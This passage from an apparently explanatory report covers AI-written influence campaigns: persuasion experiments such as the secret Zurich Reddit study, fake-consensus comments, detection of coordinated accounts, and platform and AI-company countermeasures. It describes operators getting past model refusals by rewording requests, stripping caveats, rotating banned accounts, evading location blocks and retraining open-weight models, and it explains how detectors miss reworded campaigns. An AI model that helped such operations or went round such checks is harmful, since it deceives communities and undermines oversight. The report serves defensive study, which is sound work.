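The closest field test of an insider's voice took place on r/changemyview, a subreddit with almost four million members. People post an opinion there for others to challenge, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post more than 1,500 AI-written comments without the users' knowledge or consent. Many of the comments claimed invented identities. The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025.

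The researchers never published the full study, but they summarised their results in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the "Community Aligned" condition, the comments came from a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would match the community's style and unwritten rules.

| What the model had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
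|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| The post and the author's guessed gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| The post, after fine-tuning on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters, for comparison | 3% | 2–3% |

The model trained to sound like the community did about half as well as ordinary models that had only read the post. The researchers didn't report how many posts each condition received. If the numbers were about equal, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time.

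This is the most direct evidence against the idea that an insider's voice persuades people, but the conditions differed in more than voice. The fine-tuned comments all came from GPT-4o, while the others came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. In every condition, a model picked the best of 16 drafts, and it probably had more variety to choose from when several models had written them. The researchers also didn't keep the argument the same, and a model that learns to write like the members may also learn to argue like them.

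The comparison with human commenters is weaker still. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to people or machines, and they chose each machine comment from 16 drafts, which few members would write. They made a fairer comparison with users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The fine-tuned model's success rate would have ranked in the 88th percentile of those users, and the rates for the other two conditions in the 98th and 99th.

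The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If people were more likely to delete posts when a discussion went a certain way, all the rates could be misleading. A delta is a public concession in a forum where people ask for counterarguments. It doesn't show whether the person still held the new view a week later, or whether the comment would have worked on a cycling forum where nobody had asked to have their mind changed. Some members of the community also questioned whether everyone who replied to the accounts was human.

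The experiment shows that machine-written comments could go unchallenged in an active forum for months. According to the researchers, no user suggested that AI had written them.

### How the accounts used their invented identities

Reddit later let the moderators release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label all 1,532 of them. In 43%, the writer claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or an experience like trauma. In 46%, the comment referred to someone else's identity, supposedly that of the person addressed. That label was rather loose, since one of the paper's examples merely mentions teenagers.

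About 65% of the accounts' comments appealed to the writer's supposed personal experience, while only 4% mentioned formal credentials. Claiming experience suits a deceiver because readers can ask for a source but can hardly check a stranger's past. The researchers in Zurich reviewed every comment before posting it to keep out anything harmful or unethical, but they still approved the ones with invented experiences.

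In other ways, the comments differed from those of real members. Earlier studies of the forum had found that most human counterarguments make no claim to authority. Nearly all the AI comments made one, and 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research. They also disagreed more, although the forum's rule that direct replies must challenge the post explains some of that. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare the AI comments with human ones from the same threads, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

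The accounts thus claimed to be insiders without arguing as insiders usually do, and they still won deltas. Readers cannot tell from the released comments whether the invented identities helped. The comments are not labeled by condition, so nobody can check whether the fine-tuned model argued more like a member or claimed fewer identities than the others.

### Long conversations and passing remarks

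The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on how well AI persuades people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people to discuss British policy in text chats without telling them whether their partner was human or AI. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate test, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control group, the average donation was 21 pence higher among people who talked to AI and 7 pence higher among those who talked to a canvasser.

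*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 American voters who used a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in an imagined vote. One openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

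The results are compatible, because people in the chats had to discuss the chosen issue, while the secret chatbot had to wait for an opening. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of the people with a persuasive chatbot never saw it mention basic income. The average effect on everyone is

share of people reached × average effect on those reached

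which in this case is about 0.51 × 0.068, or 0.034. (The share is below 60% because it counts only people to whom the chatbot argued the side it was assigned, and allows for similar conversations in the comparison group.) If the chatbot had reached everyone with the same effect, the result would have doubled, but a single open conversation would still have been about five times as strong.

Part of that difference comes from the message, since a typical secret conversation contained 54 words about basic income and the open one contained 212. Timing also matters because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. The estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, although Velez and colleagues caution against treating this as causal. Hackenburg and colleagues found that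 the effect of AI shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they asked people again, usually about ten months later.

An effect of 0.034 is also far below the 0.2 that Eady and colleagues could rule out. The Russian tweets could have changed people's minds as much as the secret chatbot did without the effect showing up in that study's results.

Neither of the 2026 studies tested an insider's voice. In the chats, people talked to a stranger from outside their communities and never saw anyone else agree with that stranger. In the other study, everyone knew they were using an AI assistant. A fake resident on the town forum has an advantage over the assistant, because the Mill Street thread is already about the road and the account doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. But most residents will read a short comment and move on, while the paid participants typically spent 14 minutes in conversation.

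One of Hackenburg and colleagues' tests suggests that passing as human could make AI less persuasive. They limited some AI messages to about 50 words and slowed them to the debaters' writing speed. People rated this version as more humanlike, but it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted version. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims were more persuasive, even though some claims were false.

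An account posing as a neighbour would look strange if it wrote several hundred words of facts and figures in every reply. A model trained on human comments may make fewer claims, which might also help explain why the fine-tuned model did worse on r/changemyview. This is a guess, because the Zurich researchers didn't report how many claims their comments contained.

### Speaking a group's language

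A few experiments come closer to testing the effect of voice. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, had GPT-4 write messages for and against positions on vaccine mandates, deportations and whether American elections are rigged. Some messages used the language and beliefs of Democrats or Republicans without naming the party, while others had no partisan voice. The researchers showed the messages to 4,955 Americans.

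Writing messages in the voice of the reader's own party added little. On a 100-point scale, these messages did 1.2 points better than plain ones when they argued for a position and 1.3 points worse when they argued against it, and neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4's messages generally did as well as those of political consultants or better, much as DCWeekly's AI-written articles did about as well as copied ones.

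The wrong voice could make a message less persuasive, however. Messages against vaccine mandates were 3.7 points less persuasive in the other party's voice than in the reader's own. The reader's own party's voice did no better than plain text, so nearly all of that gap came from the other party's voice doing worse. Messages claiming that elections are rigged had a similar gap of 4.3 points, but the other four comparisons showed no clear difference. The main benefit of imitation for an operator may be that readers don't dismiss the writer as an outsider.

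These results are weak evidence about whether a good imitation of an insider would change minds. Readers recognised the intended party only 46% of the time, so GPT-4 may not have sounded much like a partisan. The party versions also changed the beliefs in a message, not just its wording, and a political party has far more members and fewer private customs than a breast cancer forum. A model fine-tuned on a close-knit community's posts might be more persuasive or, as on r/changemyview, less.

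*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) offers some evidence that people are more receptive to partners who seem to belong to their group. Participants exchanged expressions with partners, guessed whether each partner was a person or an AI, and rated how willing they were to adopt the partner's expression. They were less willing when they thought the partner was an AI, but more willing when the expression was close to what the group already used. Their reluctance to adopt expressions from suspected AIs weakened as the share of AI agents in the group grew. Both tendencies could help a model that writes like the group spread a phrase. But someone who starts calling the road closure "the Mill Street mess" hasn't necessarily changed their mind about the closure.

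### What a row of agreeing comments does

There is better evidence that apparent agreement affects readers. In *Science by social media*, Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2019) showed 393 Americans a blog post that either accepted or rejected the finding that people are warming the planet. Below the post were ten comments under ten invented names, which either all agreed with it or all disagreed.

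| Post's position on human-caused warming | Comments | Estimated number of readers who agree with the post, out of 100 | Reader's own support for the post (1–5) | Reader's belief in human-caused warming (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | Agree with the post | 64.7 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| Accepts it | Disagree with the post | 48.1 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Rejects it | Agree with the post | 63.5 | 3.46 | 2.99 |
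| Rejects it | Disagree with the post | 47.8 | 3.10 | 3.19 |

The comments changed people's estimates of how many readers agreed by about 16 percentage points. They changed support for the post by almost 0.4 on a five-point scale, or about 9% of its range. Belief in human-caused warming moved by 0.2 after one post and hardly at all after the other. Comments from ten strangers could thus make an opinion look much more common and somewhat change how people received a post, while having little effect on a belief that many of them had probably held for years. Comments might have more influence on newer opinions, such as those about a road closure announced last week.

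The comments averaged about 100 words and gave reasons, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the number of supporters. Some readers may have changed their minds because the comments contained a good argument.

In *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, Zerback and Töpfl tested comments that imitated Russian propaganda and found that a few were enough to distort readers' impressions of public opinion. Of the three kinds of advance warning they tried, only rebutting the same arguments readers would later see helped, and the effect soon faded. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, a study of 2,353 people, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) reported that such comments also affected readers' own opinions.

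Commenters may not need to seem like members of a community to change minds. In *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media* (2025), participants chose among several opinions, read comments of unknown origin and then chose again. When the comments promoted the second most popular opinion, it overtook the most popular one in 70% of cases. If the two opinions were nearly tied at first, only a few people had to switch for this to happen.

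Several AI agents also seem to persuade people more than one does. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people discussed social issues with either one agent or several that shared a view. Those who talked with several felt more pressure to agree and changed their opinions more. Several agents may also have offered a wider range of arguments than one could.

These experiments support part of Schroeder and colleagues' claim. Invented supporters can make an opinion look more common, and some readers move towards it. None of the experiments shows that people follow their peers more than evidence, because none compared the two. They also presented the comments to people who had agreed to read them, so they did not test whether an influence operation could get people to see its comments. The experiments did not need a model trained on a community's posts, which would be more useful where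 readers know one another well enough to notice ten strangers.

### How to isolate the voice

None of these experiments kept both the argument and the number of supporters the same while changing only whether the writer sounded like a member. Such an experiment could use closed copies of threads, as in the trial with moderators, but with consenting ordinary members of several forums as the readers.

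The researchers would have a language model write one argument in several voices: plain English, the platform's general style, the forum's own style and a rival forum's style. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) recommends language models for the reverse task, producing different arguments in a consistent tone, style and format. People who didn't know the purpose of the experiment would check that every version made the same claims, since the number of claims can itself affect persuasion.

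Some members would see one account make the argument, and others would see five accounts support it, with the extra four agreeing but adding no new reasons. The researchers would record whether members stopped to read the posts, whether they took the writers for fellow members, what they thought of the proposal, and how many members they believed shared the writers' view. A month later, they would ask again about the proposal and how many members seemed to share the writers' view. If writing in the forum's style made the writers more believable but changed opinions no more than plain English did, the style would work as a disguise but not as persuasion.

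The practical difficulty is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about

16/*d*²

people in each group. An effect as large as that of the open conversation about basic income would need only about 120 people per group. An effect of 0.1 would need 1,600, and one as small as that of the secret chatbot would need almost 14,000. Asking members for their opinions beforehand would reduce these numbers, but few small forums have that many active members. The researchers would have to combine many forums and train a separate model for each, and they might still miss an effect that would matter in a close vote.

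## Finding the accounts instead of the text

The town forum's administrator can notice something odd about the accounts behind the forty posts about Mill Street without knowing who wrote them. The accounts may all have registered in the same fortnight, logged in from the same internet address and posted in no other thread. A language model can give each account its own way of writing, but the employee still has to open the accounts, connect them to the internet and direct them at the same target, and each step can leave traces unrelated to wording.

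*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes between detecting suspicious text, detecting suspicious accounts, and searching for whole campaigns across a network. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026), in *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report for NATO's strategic communications centre, recommend prioritising the search for coordination over content moderation. They argue that the harm comes more from faked agreement than from any single post.

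### What accounts under common control share

Most network methods look for accounts that do the same things more often than chance would explain. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) linked accounts that used the same hashtags, links or images, posted similar text, or reposted the same people. Investigators can compare posting times and account creation dates in the same way.

A raw count of what two accounts share can mislead. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, compared channels on the messaging service Telegram, their first count of similar posts ranked large news channels above a planted campaign, because outlets covering the same events inevitably publish many similar posts. They therefore adjusted for how much each channel posts. If two channels have *c* similar pairs of posts between them, and published *n₁* and *n₂* posts in total, the strength of their tie is

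*c* / √(*n₁* × *n₂*)

Two news channels with 1,000 posts each and 50 pairs of similar posts between them would score 0.05. Two campaign channels with 100 posts each and 30 pairs would score 0.3, although they have fewer such pairs.

### Judging an account by all its posts

Evidence from text also becomes stronger when an investigator combines many posts. Dawkins and colleagues' best classifier was right on 71.6% of posts when it faced fine-tuned GPT-4o. Suppose an investigator runs it on 50 posts from one account, accepts the majority verdict and settles ties with a coin toss. If the classifier is right on each post with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of misjudging the account is

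Σ C(50, *k*) *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ + ½ C(50, 25) *p*²⁵(1 − *p*)²⁵

where the sum runs over every *k* from 0 to 24, and C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* posts the classifier gets right.

| Accuracy on one post | Accounts misjudged from 50 posts |
|---|---|
| 71.6% | 0.07% |
| 66.7% | 0.8% |
| 55% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% |

With a classifier that is 71.6% accurate, the investigator would wrongly flag about 7 of 9,900 genuine accounts, compared with about 2,812 if the classifier were used on single posts.

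The mistakes probably aren't independent, however, because one person wrote all 50 posts. Suppose the classifier is right on 77% of the posts by each of 90% of members, but on only 23% of the posts by each of the other 10%, perhaps because they write in short, predictable sentences. Its average accuracy is still 71.6%. But the majority verdict is now wrong for nearly all of that 10%, so the investigator wrongly flags about 990 of the 9,900 genuine accounts. Collecting more posts from them would only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

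The calculation also assumes that the classifier was trained on text from the operator's own model. A classifier trained on a sister model's text, which was right on 66.7% of posts, would still be useful if its results on 50 posts were combined. But GPTZero and Binoculars were right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing, so combining their results on 50 posts wouldn't help.

*TRACE-Bot* (2026) runs Fast-DetectGPT and a similar tool on every tweet from an account, then records the average score, the spread, the highest and lowest scores, and the share of tweets that score above a threshold. The figures other than the average could help detect an account whose owner writes most of the posts and leaves the rest to a model, since the machine-written posts might barely change the average.

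An account's posts may also be too consistent. The eight political personas in Olejnik's experiment kept to their politics across 180 Reddit discussions. A copy of one of the models that wrote the replies scored how well each reply fitted its persona's ideology. These scores varied by about 6% of their average for a typical persona and 23% for the least steady one. The far-left and far-right personas seemed to become more partisan when challenged. Depending on the model, 42–64% of their replies to an original post were strongly partisan, compared with 69–85% of their replies to a counter-argument.

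Olejnik concludes that the consistency of such personas, which makes them useful to an operator, could also expose them, and suggests that investigators watch how consistent an account's opinions and rhetoric are across conversations. This is plausible, but the experiment tested no detector and had no human comparison group, and a real cyclist who has opposed helmet laws for ten years may be just as consistent. The personas were also given the same instructions again for every reply, so the results can't show how consistent one would seem after months of conversation with the same people.

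### When no two posts are alike

The older method of searching for copied text still finds many accounts. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) used it to study Chinese-language activity in the Japanese-language part of X and identified 734,173 accounts that had posted identical or nearly identical text. Together they published 495 million such posts between May 2024 and March 2026. Many operators evidently don't vary their wording, but a search for copies can't show how many others do.

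To measure what detectors miss, researchers need to know in advance which accounts belong to a campaign, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis created their own campaign. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025. They then had a language model write posts for invented channels, mixing ordinary news with a fictional story that the campaign was supposed to promote. They added these posts to their copy of the data and never published them on Telegram.

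They report each detector's AUC at telling campaign channels from genuine ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

| What the detector looked for | When the campaign's posts had it | When they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts at nearly the same time | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| The same web link | Perfect | No better than guessing |

Each detector worked only while the campaign behaved in the way the detector was built to find. A language model can easily reword posts so that they are no longer identical. A detector that compared words and phrases kept some of its accuracy after rewording, but did worse when the campaign was small or its story contained no distinctive names.

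Comparing meaning worked much better. This method used a model that gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings, even in different languages. It perfectly separated every campaign that pushed its story often, including those where half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

Quieter campaigns were harder to detect. For one kind, the AUC was still 0.87, which means that about 13% of the genuine channels, or as many as 25, ranked above a typical campaign channel. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would usually have found no members of the campaign.

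Lowering the threshold enough to catch 80% of that campaign's channels would have flagged about 17% of the genuine ones, and the error rate varied by group. The detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were very small. The channels most likely to be wrongly flagged were those that resemble one another because they relay the same news agencies or state outlets.

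Some of these apparent mistakes may have been correct. Nobody knows which real channels secretly work together, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to count them all as genuine.

### Campaigns inside a simulation

Other researchers simulate the ordinary users as well as the campaign. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 50 AI agents on an imitation of Twitter. Ten acted as operators who had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. In one version, the operators were told only their goal. In another they were also told who their teammates were, and in a third they met privately every few rounds to agree on a strategy.

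| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible links between operators that existed | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Operators' reposts that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity in meaning between agents' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what agents reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Agents that were told only who their teammates were worked together almost as closely as agents that held meetings. One agent wrote that it had reposted a message because several teammates already had. Without instructions on how to coordinate, the agents repeated one another's themes and formed a tight cluster, the kind of pattern that network methods look for.

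Orlando and colleagues didn't test whether a detector could find that cluster, and their setup probably made it stand out. All ten operators promoted the same candidate, while the ordinary agents came from two opposing camps and had less reason to write alike.

Olejnik later built a much larger simulation with Schroeder and other researchers behind the swarm argument. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) runs a campaign through ten phases, from studying the audience to evaluating the results, with up to 100,000 simulated citizens. The main experiments used 10,000 citizens and 1,000 campaign agents, and compared each run with a matching run without the campaign. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34.

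These figures depend on a rule the researchers wrote. For each post a simulated citizen sees, another model rates how persuasive it is and which side it favors. The program multiplies that score by factors such as the citizen's trust in the source, and shifts the citizen's belief by the result. A campaign that shows citizens enough relevant posts will therefore almost certainly have some effect on their beliefs. Olejnik and colleagues say their results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

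IO Factory doesn't test detectors either. It reports a score of 1.000 for coordinated posting in both main experiments, but no score for the runs without a campaign. It does record who posted what, who saw it and what happened next, so other researchers could use that data to test a detector against a complete answer key.

TeleTwin shows how badly such a test can go. Antonakaki and Ioannidis added campaigns to real data and also built a simulated Telegram, in which one language model wrote the posts for 100 channels, each based on a real channel's past posts. The simulation reproduced some of the real network's behaviour. When the war between Israel and Iran began in June 2025, the simulated channels started posting more about the conflict without being told to, but their output only doubled, while that of the real channels rose more than tenfold.

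The researchers then placed their campaigns inside this artificial network, and every detector failed. The method based on meaning, which had perfectly detected the same kind of reworded campaign in real data, scored about 0.6. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels, it also had to flag more than half of the ordinary channels.

The campaign was hard to detect mainly because the ordinary channels already looked coordinated. The same model wrote for all of them and they reacted to the same news, so a typical ordinary channel scored about 40 times higher for similarity to other channels than one in the real data. The campaign's channels also published more ordinary posts than in the earlier test, which weakened the signal further.

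A simulation can therefore make detection look easy or impossible, depending on how its builders create the ordinary users. The operators are invented too, and may not behave like real ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis' campaign channels had two weeks of history, whereas real operators may spend months building an account's credibility, use human staff or change tactics after losing accounts. Putting an invented campaign into real data makes the ordinary users real, but not the operators. The detection failure inside TeleTwin may also occur on real platforms if posts become more alike as more people use language models to write them.

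### What investigators can see

Investigations often begin with clues that detectors weren't built to find. Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media* recounts how Graphika noticed that the "Falsos Amigos" sites, a group of supposedly independent news websites, followed the posting schedule of the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN to the minute. A French government agency later identified 13 sites and concluded that CGTN managed them. Timing also linked the news sites of the French advertising agency LKM. Anthropic found that these sites had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

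Usually no single investigator has all the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that operations rarely stay on one platform. A social media company can see the phone numbers and internet addresses its accounts use, but not the prompts that an AI company can read. Outside researchers can normally see only what is public.

Researchers have lost access to much of the platform data they could use to find these accounts. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Olejnik and colleagues point out that restricted and scattered data can hide how a campaign moves between platforms, and that the most important signs of a campaign may become clear only afterwards.

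Lost access makes campaigns harder to find and new detectors harder to check. Schoch and colleagues could measure how many accounts their method caught because Twitter had already exposed nearly all the campaigns they studied. Telegram publishes no information about the accounts it removes. Even where platforms publish lists of removed accounts, Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that the lists are incomplete and favour the kinds of campaign that platforms already know how to find. A detector could score well on these lists and still miss a campaign that imitates a community convincingly.

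### A campaign or a residents' association

Genuine supporters also post at similar times. If two residents each post once about Mill Street at a random hour of the week, the chance that they post in the same hour is 1 in 168. But if the council announces the closure at six in the evening and both respond within four hours, the chance is 1 in 4. A detector that assumes random posting times will therefore mistake angry neighbours for a coordinated campaign.

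Predictable events can have the same effect on groups that do plan together. In an earlier study, *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that channels prepare posts ahead of diplomatic meetings and then publish similar material in a burst. They also found that any single measure can mislead. Rybar, a Russian-language Telegram channel, looked suspicious because its posts were similar to one another, though a narrow choice of subjects could explain this. But it shared almost no phrases with the English-language channels, because it wrote in Russian.

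Many published tests of bot detectors avoid these hard cases. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* warns that detectors often get inflated scores because researchers choose genuine users at random. It recommends including genuine users who post as often as bots do, and training on one election but testing on later discussions, since personas change. An equivalent test for a forum would use posts from an evening when a real residents' association had asked its members to write in.

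Fake accounts are even harder to identify when their campaign succeeds. In TeleTwin's artificial network, some ordinary channels that saw the campaign's story began to repeat it in their own words. In each run of one experiment, the detector wrongly flagged roughly 65 ordinary channels, 11 of which had repeated the story this way. On the town forum, a resident who was persuaded by the bus argument and repeated it could be mistaken for another fake account.

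Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that account histories, changes in the network over time and the direction of influence could help distinguish a campaign's accounts from those of people it has persuaded. The forum's administrator could check whether an account had discussed other subjects for years, and whether it made the bus argument before or after the suspected fakes did. Login records would be stronger evidence of common control, but the administrator would have to interpret them carefully, because everyone who posts from the town library shares an internet address.

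## What AI companies, platforms and researchers do about it

The car-park employee needs a model to write the Mill Street campaign's posts, accounts to publish them, and residents who read them without suspicion. AI companies, platforms and researchers can interfere at different points. AI companies have the earliest chance because they may see a campaign before anyone posts anything.

### Refusals, bans and shared tips

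Anthropic prohibits coordinated inauthentic behaviour on its services. Its model Claude refuses some requests, its software scans for signs of misuse, and its investigators ban accounts they trace to an operation. In the nine influence operations the company described in September 2026, Claude refused most reliably when a request was plainly harmful in itself, such as a request to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants.

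Operators often got part of what they wanted by rewording a refused request, as those in Bangui and Malaysia did. In a Russian state-media operation, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. The Kenyan marketer openly asked for tweets that would pass as spontaneous comment, and Anthropic mentions no refusal in that case.

Published cases probably understate how well refusals work, since an operator who gives up after the first refusal leaves no campaign to describe. But a model also has to rely on what its users tell it. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces a prompt from the University of Zurich's secret experiment on r/changemyview. The researchers asked a model to infer Reddit users' age, ethnicity and politics from their past posts.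 They told the model, which had no way to check, that these users had given informed consent, when nobody had asked them.

Bans have a similar weakness, because banned users can return with new accounts. The operator of the Bangladeshi fake-news business rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expects whoever was behind it to try again, so it has built software to recognise the operation's habits, which are harder to change than an email address. Anthropic also blocks access from Iran, but the Iranian propaganda officials got around this by hiding their location.

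Companies can make a ban more disruptive to an operator by telling one another about it. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service, which led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation. Anthropic published a technical identifier that ties the French advertising agency's roughly 70 news sites to a single account, so that other companies can find the rest of the network. This works only if the operator keeps using companies that share information with each other.

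None of these measures binds someone who runs a fine-tuned open-weight model on their own computer. There is no account to ban, and no company sees the prompts. The model may have learned to refuse some requests, but the operator can change that with further training. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) adds that users can sometimes delete the code that hides a detectable signal, or watermark, in a model's output. A licence can forbid propaganda, but the company that wrote it can't see who is breaking it or take back downloaded copies.

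### What researchers release, and whom they ask

University researchers built most of the known models that imitate whole communities, and nearly all recent ones use open weights. What the researchers publish could therefore save someone running an influence operation some work. Releasing a finished model carries the most risk, because anyone can use it immediately. Releasing code saves an operator less work, because the papers usually already describe the method.

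Researchers have no common practice for sharing their data, code and models. Chu et al. give a public address for their data and code in a footnote on the first page, but their ethics statement promises the code only in response to eligible requests. He et al. advise keeping community models in controlled research settings.

If researchers keep a model's output secret, others can't check a claim that it imitates a community well. Such checks would be useful for Chu and colleagues' most striking result, which rests on one annotator. Defenders also need examples to train their classifiers on. Dawkins and colleagues' classifier did much better when it had trained on posts from a model similar to the operator's. Giving vetted researchers access to a model without publishing its weights seems a sensible compromise, although somebody has to run the service and do the vetting.

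Researchers who withhold a model still have obligations to the people whose posts it was trained on. Some of the tweets Chu and colleagues collected disclosed diagnoses and personal struggles, and many of the writers had assumed they were anonymous. The researchers anonymised the tweets before training because someone could otherwise have worked out who wrote them. They argue that studying a community as a whole avoids diagnosing individuals without permission, but they also see a risk that a platform might punish members who aren't ill, and that members who expect surveillance might censor themselves or leave.

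The Zurich researchers went further and posted in the community they were studying. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that nobody had asked the moderators, who would have refused. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The committee now plans stricter reviews and wants researchers to coordinate with online communities before an experiment begins.

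It seems reasonable to require more consent the more directly researchers interact with the community. For a model trained on old public posts and kept in a laboratory, notice and a way to opt out might be enough. Posting among members should require at least the moderators' agreement, although moderators who can refuse on a forum's behalf can hardly consent for each member to be deceived.

### What Reddit changed

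Reddit banned the Zurich accounts, removed their comments and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had not known about the experiment. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, Lee also said Reddit had been able to detect many of the fake accounts. But the researchers kept posting for about four months, and the moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers.

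In May 2025, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the site would need to know whether its users were human and, in some places, whether they were adults. Social Media Today quotes his promise that Reddit would never want to know their names. Reddit gave details in March 2026. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) explains that permitted automated accounts now carry an "App" label, and that Reddit may ask an account that behaves like a bot to confirm that a person is behind it. Accounts that fail may be restricted. Reddit was already removing about 100,000 accounts a day.

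Huffman described such checks as "rare", and Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that they began with passkeys and Face ID. These show that someone is holding the phone, but not whether that person has other accounts. If Reddit checked all forty Mill Street accounts, the car-park employee could pass every check with the same face. An employee who pasted in the model's text by hand might not trigger a check.

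The label is also weak because only honest operators will register for it. Reddit has no site-wide ban on AI-written posts, because many members use AI to help them write. Each community sets its own rules, so volunteer moderators have to enforce them with text detectors and may wrongly accuse members.

By July 2026, Reddit's updated systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026). The figure does not include the spam Reddit missed. In November, *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), from the commentary site Novaknown, pointed out that Reddit still asked users to prove they were human only when it suspected a bot. Advertising had brought in $847 million of the company's $895 million revenue in the third quarter. A platform that earns money from activity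 has a reason not to search too thoroughly for fake users, though too many of them can also destroy it. Digg, a competitor, shut down in March 2026 after failing to contain its bots, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*.

Other platforms label content or show where accounts are based. YouTube's AI labels didn't stop viewers from subscribing to the channels with artificial presenters that Graphika found. Labels on AI-written text also miss accounts that only repost what real people wrote, and Adler and colleagues give the example of many AI-run accounts doing this to push an agenda. Since November 2025, X has shown the country or region where it believes an account is based. That can expose a supposed Texan who posts from abroad, unless the operator uses a VPN, as the Iranian officials did. It wouldn't expose the car-park employee, who does live in the town.

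### Proving that one is a person without saying which

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials as a way to limit how many accounts one person can open while keeping that person anonymous. A personhood credential is a digital certificate, stored on something like a phone, that reveals only that its holder is a real person.

A resident first enrols with an issuer, which could be a government office or a private organisation. The issuer asks for evidence that depends on an offline process, such as a passport, and checks that it has not already given this person a credential. It should keep as little information as possible. The credential expires or needs renewing periodically, which makes a stolen or sold one less useful.

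When the resident joins the town forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic method of convincing the forum that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The forum also needs to know whether the same credential has already opened an account there. One common solution is for the phone to keep a secret number *s* and calculate

code = H(*s*, name of the service)

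where H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The proof also shows that the code comes from a certified secret. The resident gets the same code every time at the forum, so the forum would notice a second sign-up. At a dating site, the same secret gives a different code, and the two sites can't tell that the codes belong to one person. The issuer can't tell either, provided that it certified *s* without seeing it, which existing cryptographic methods allow.

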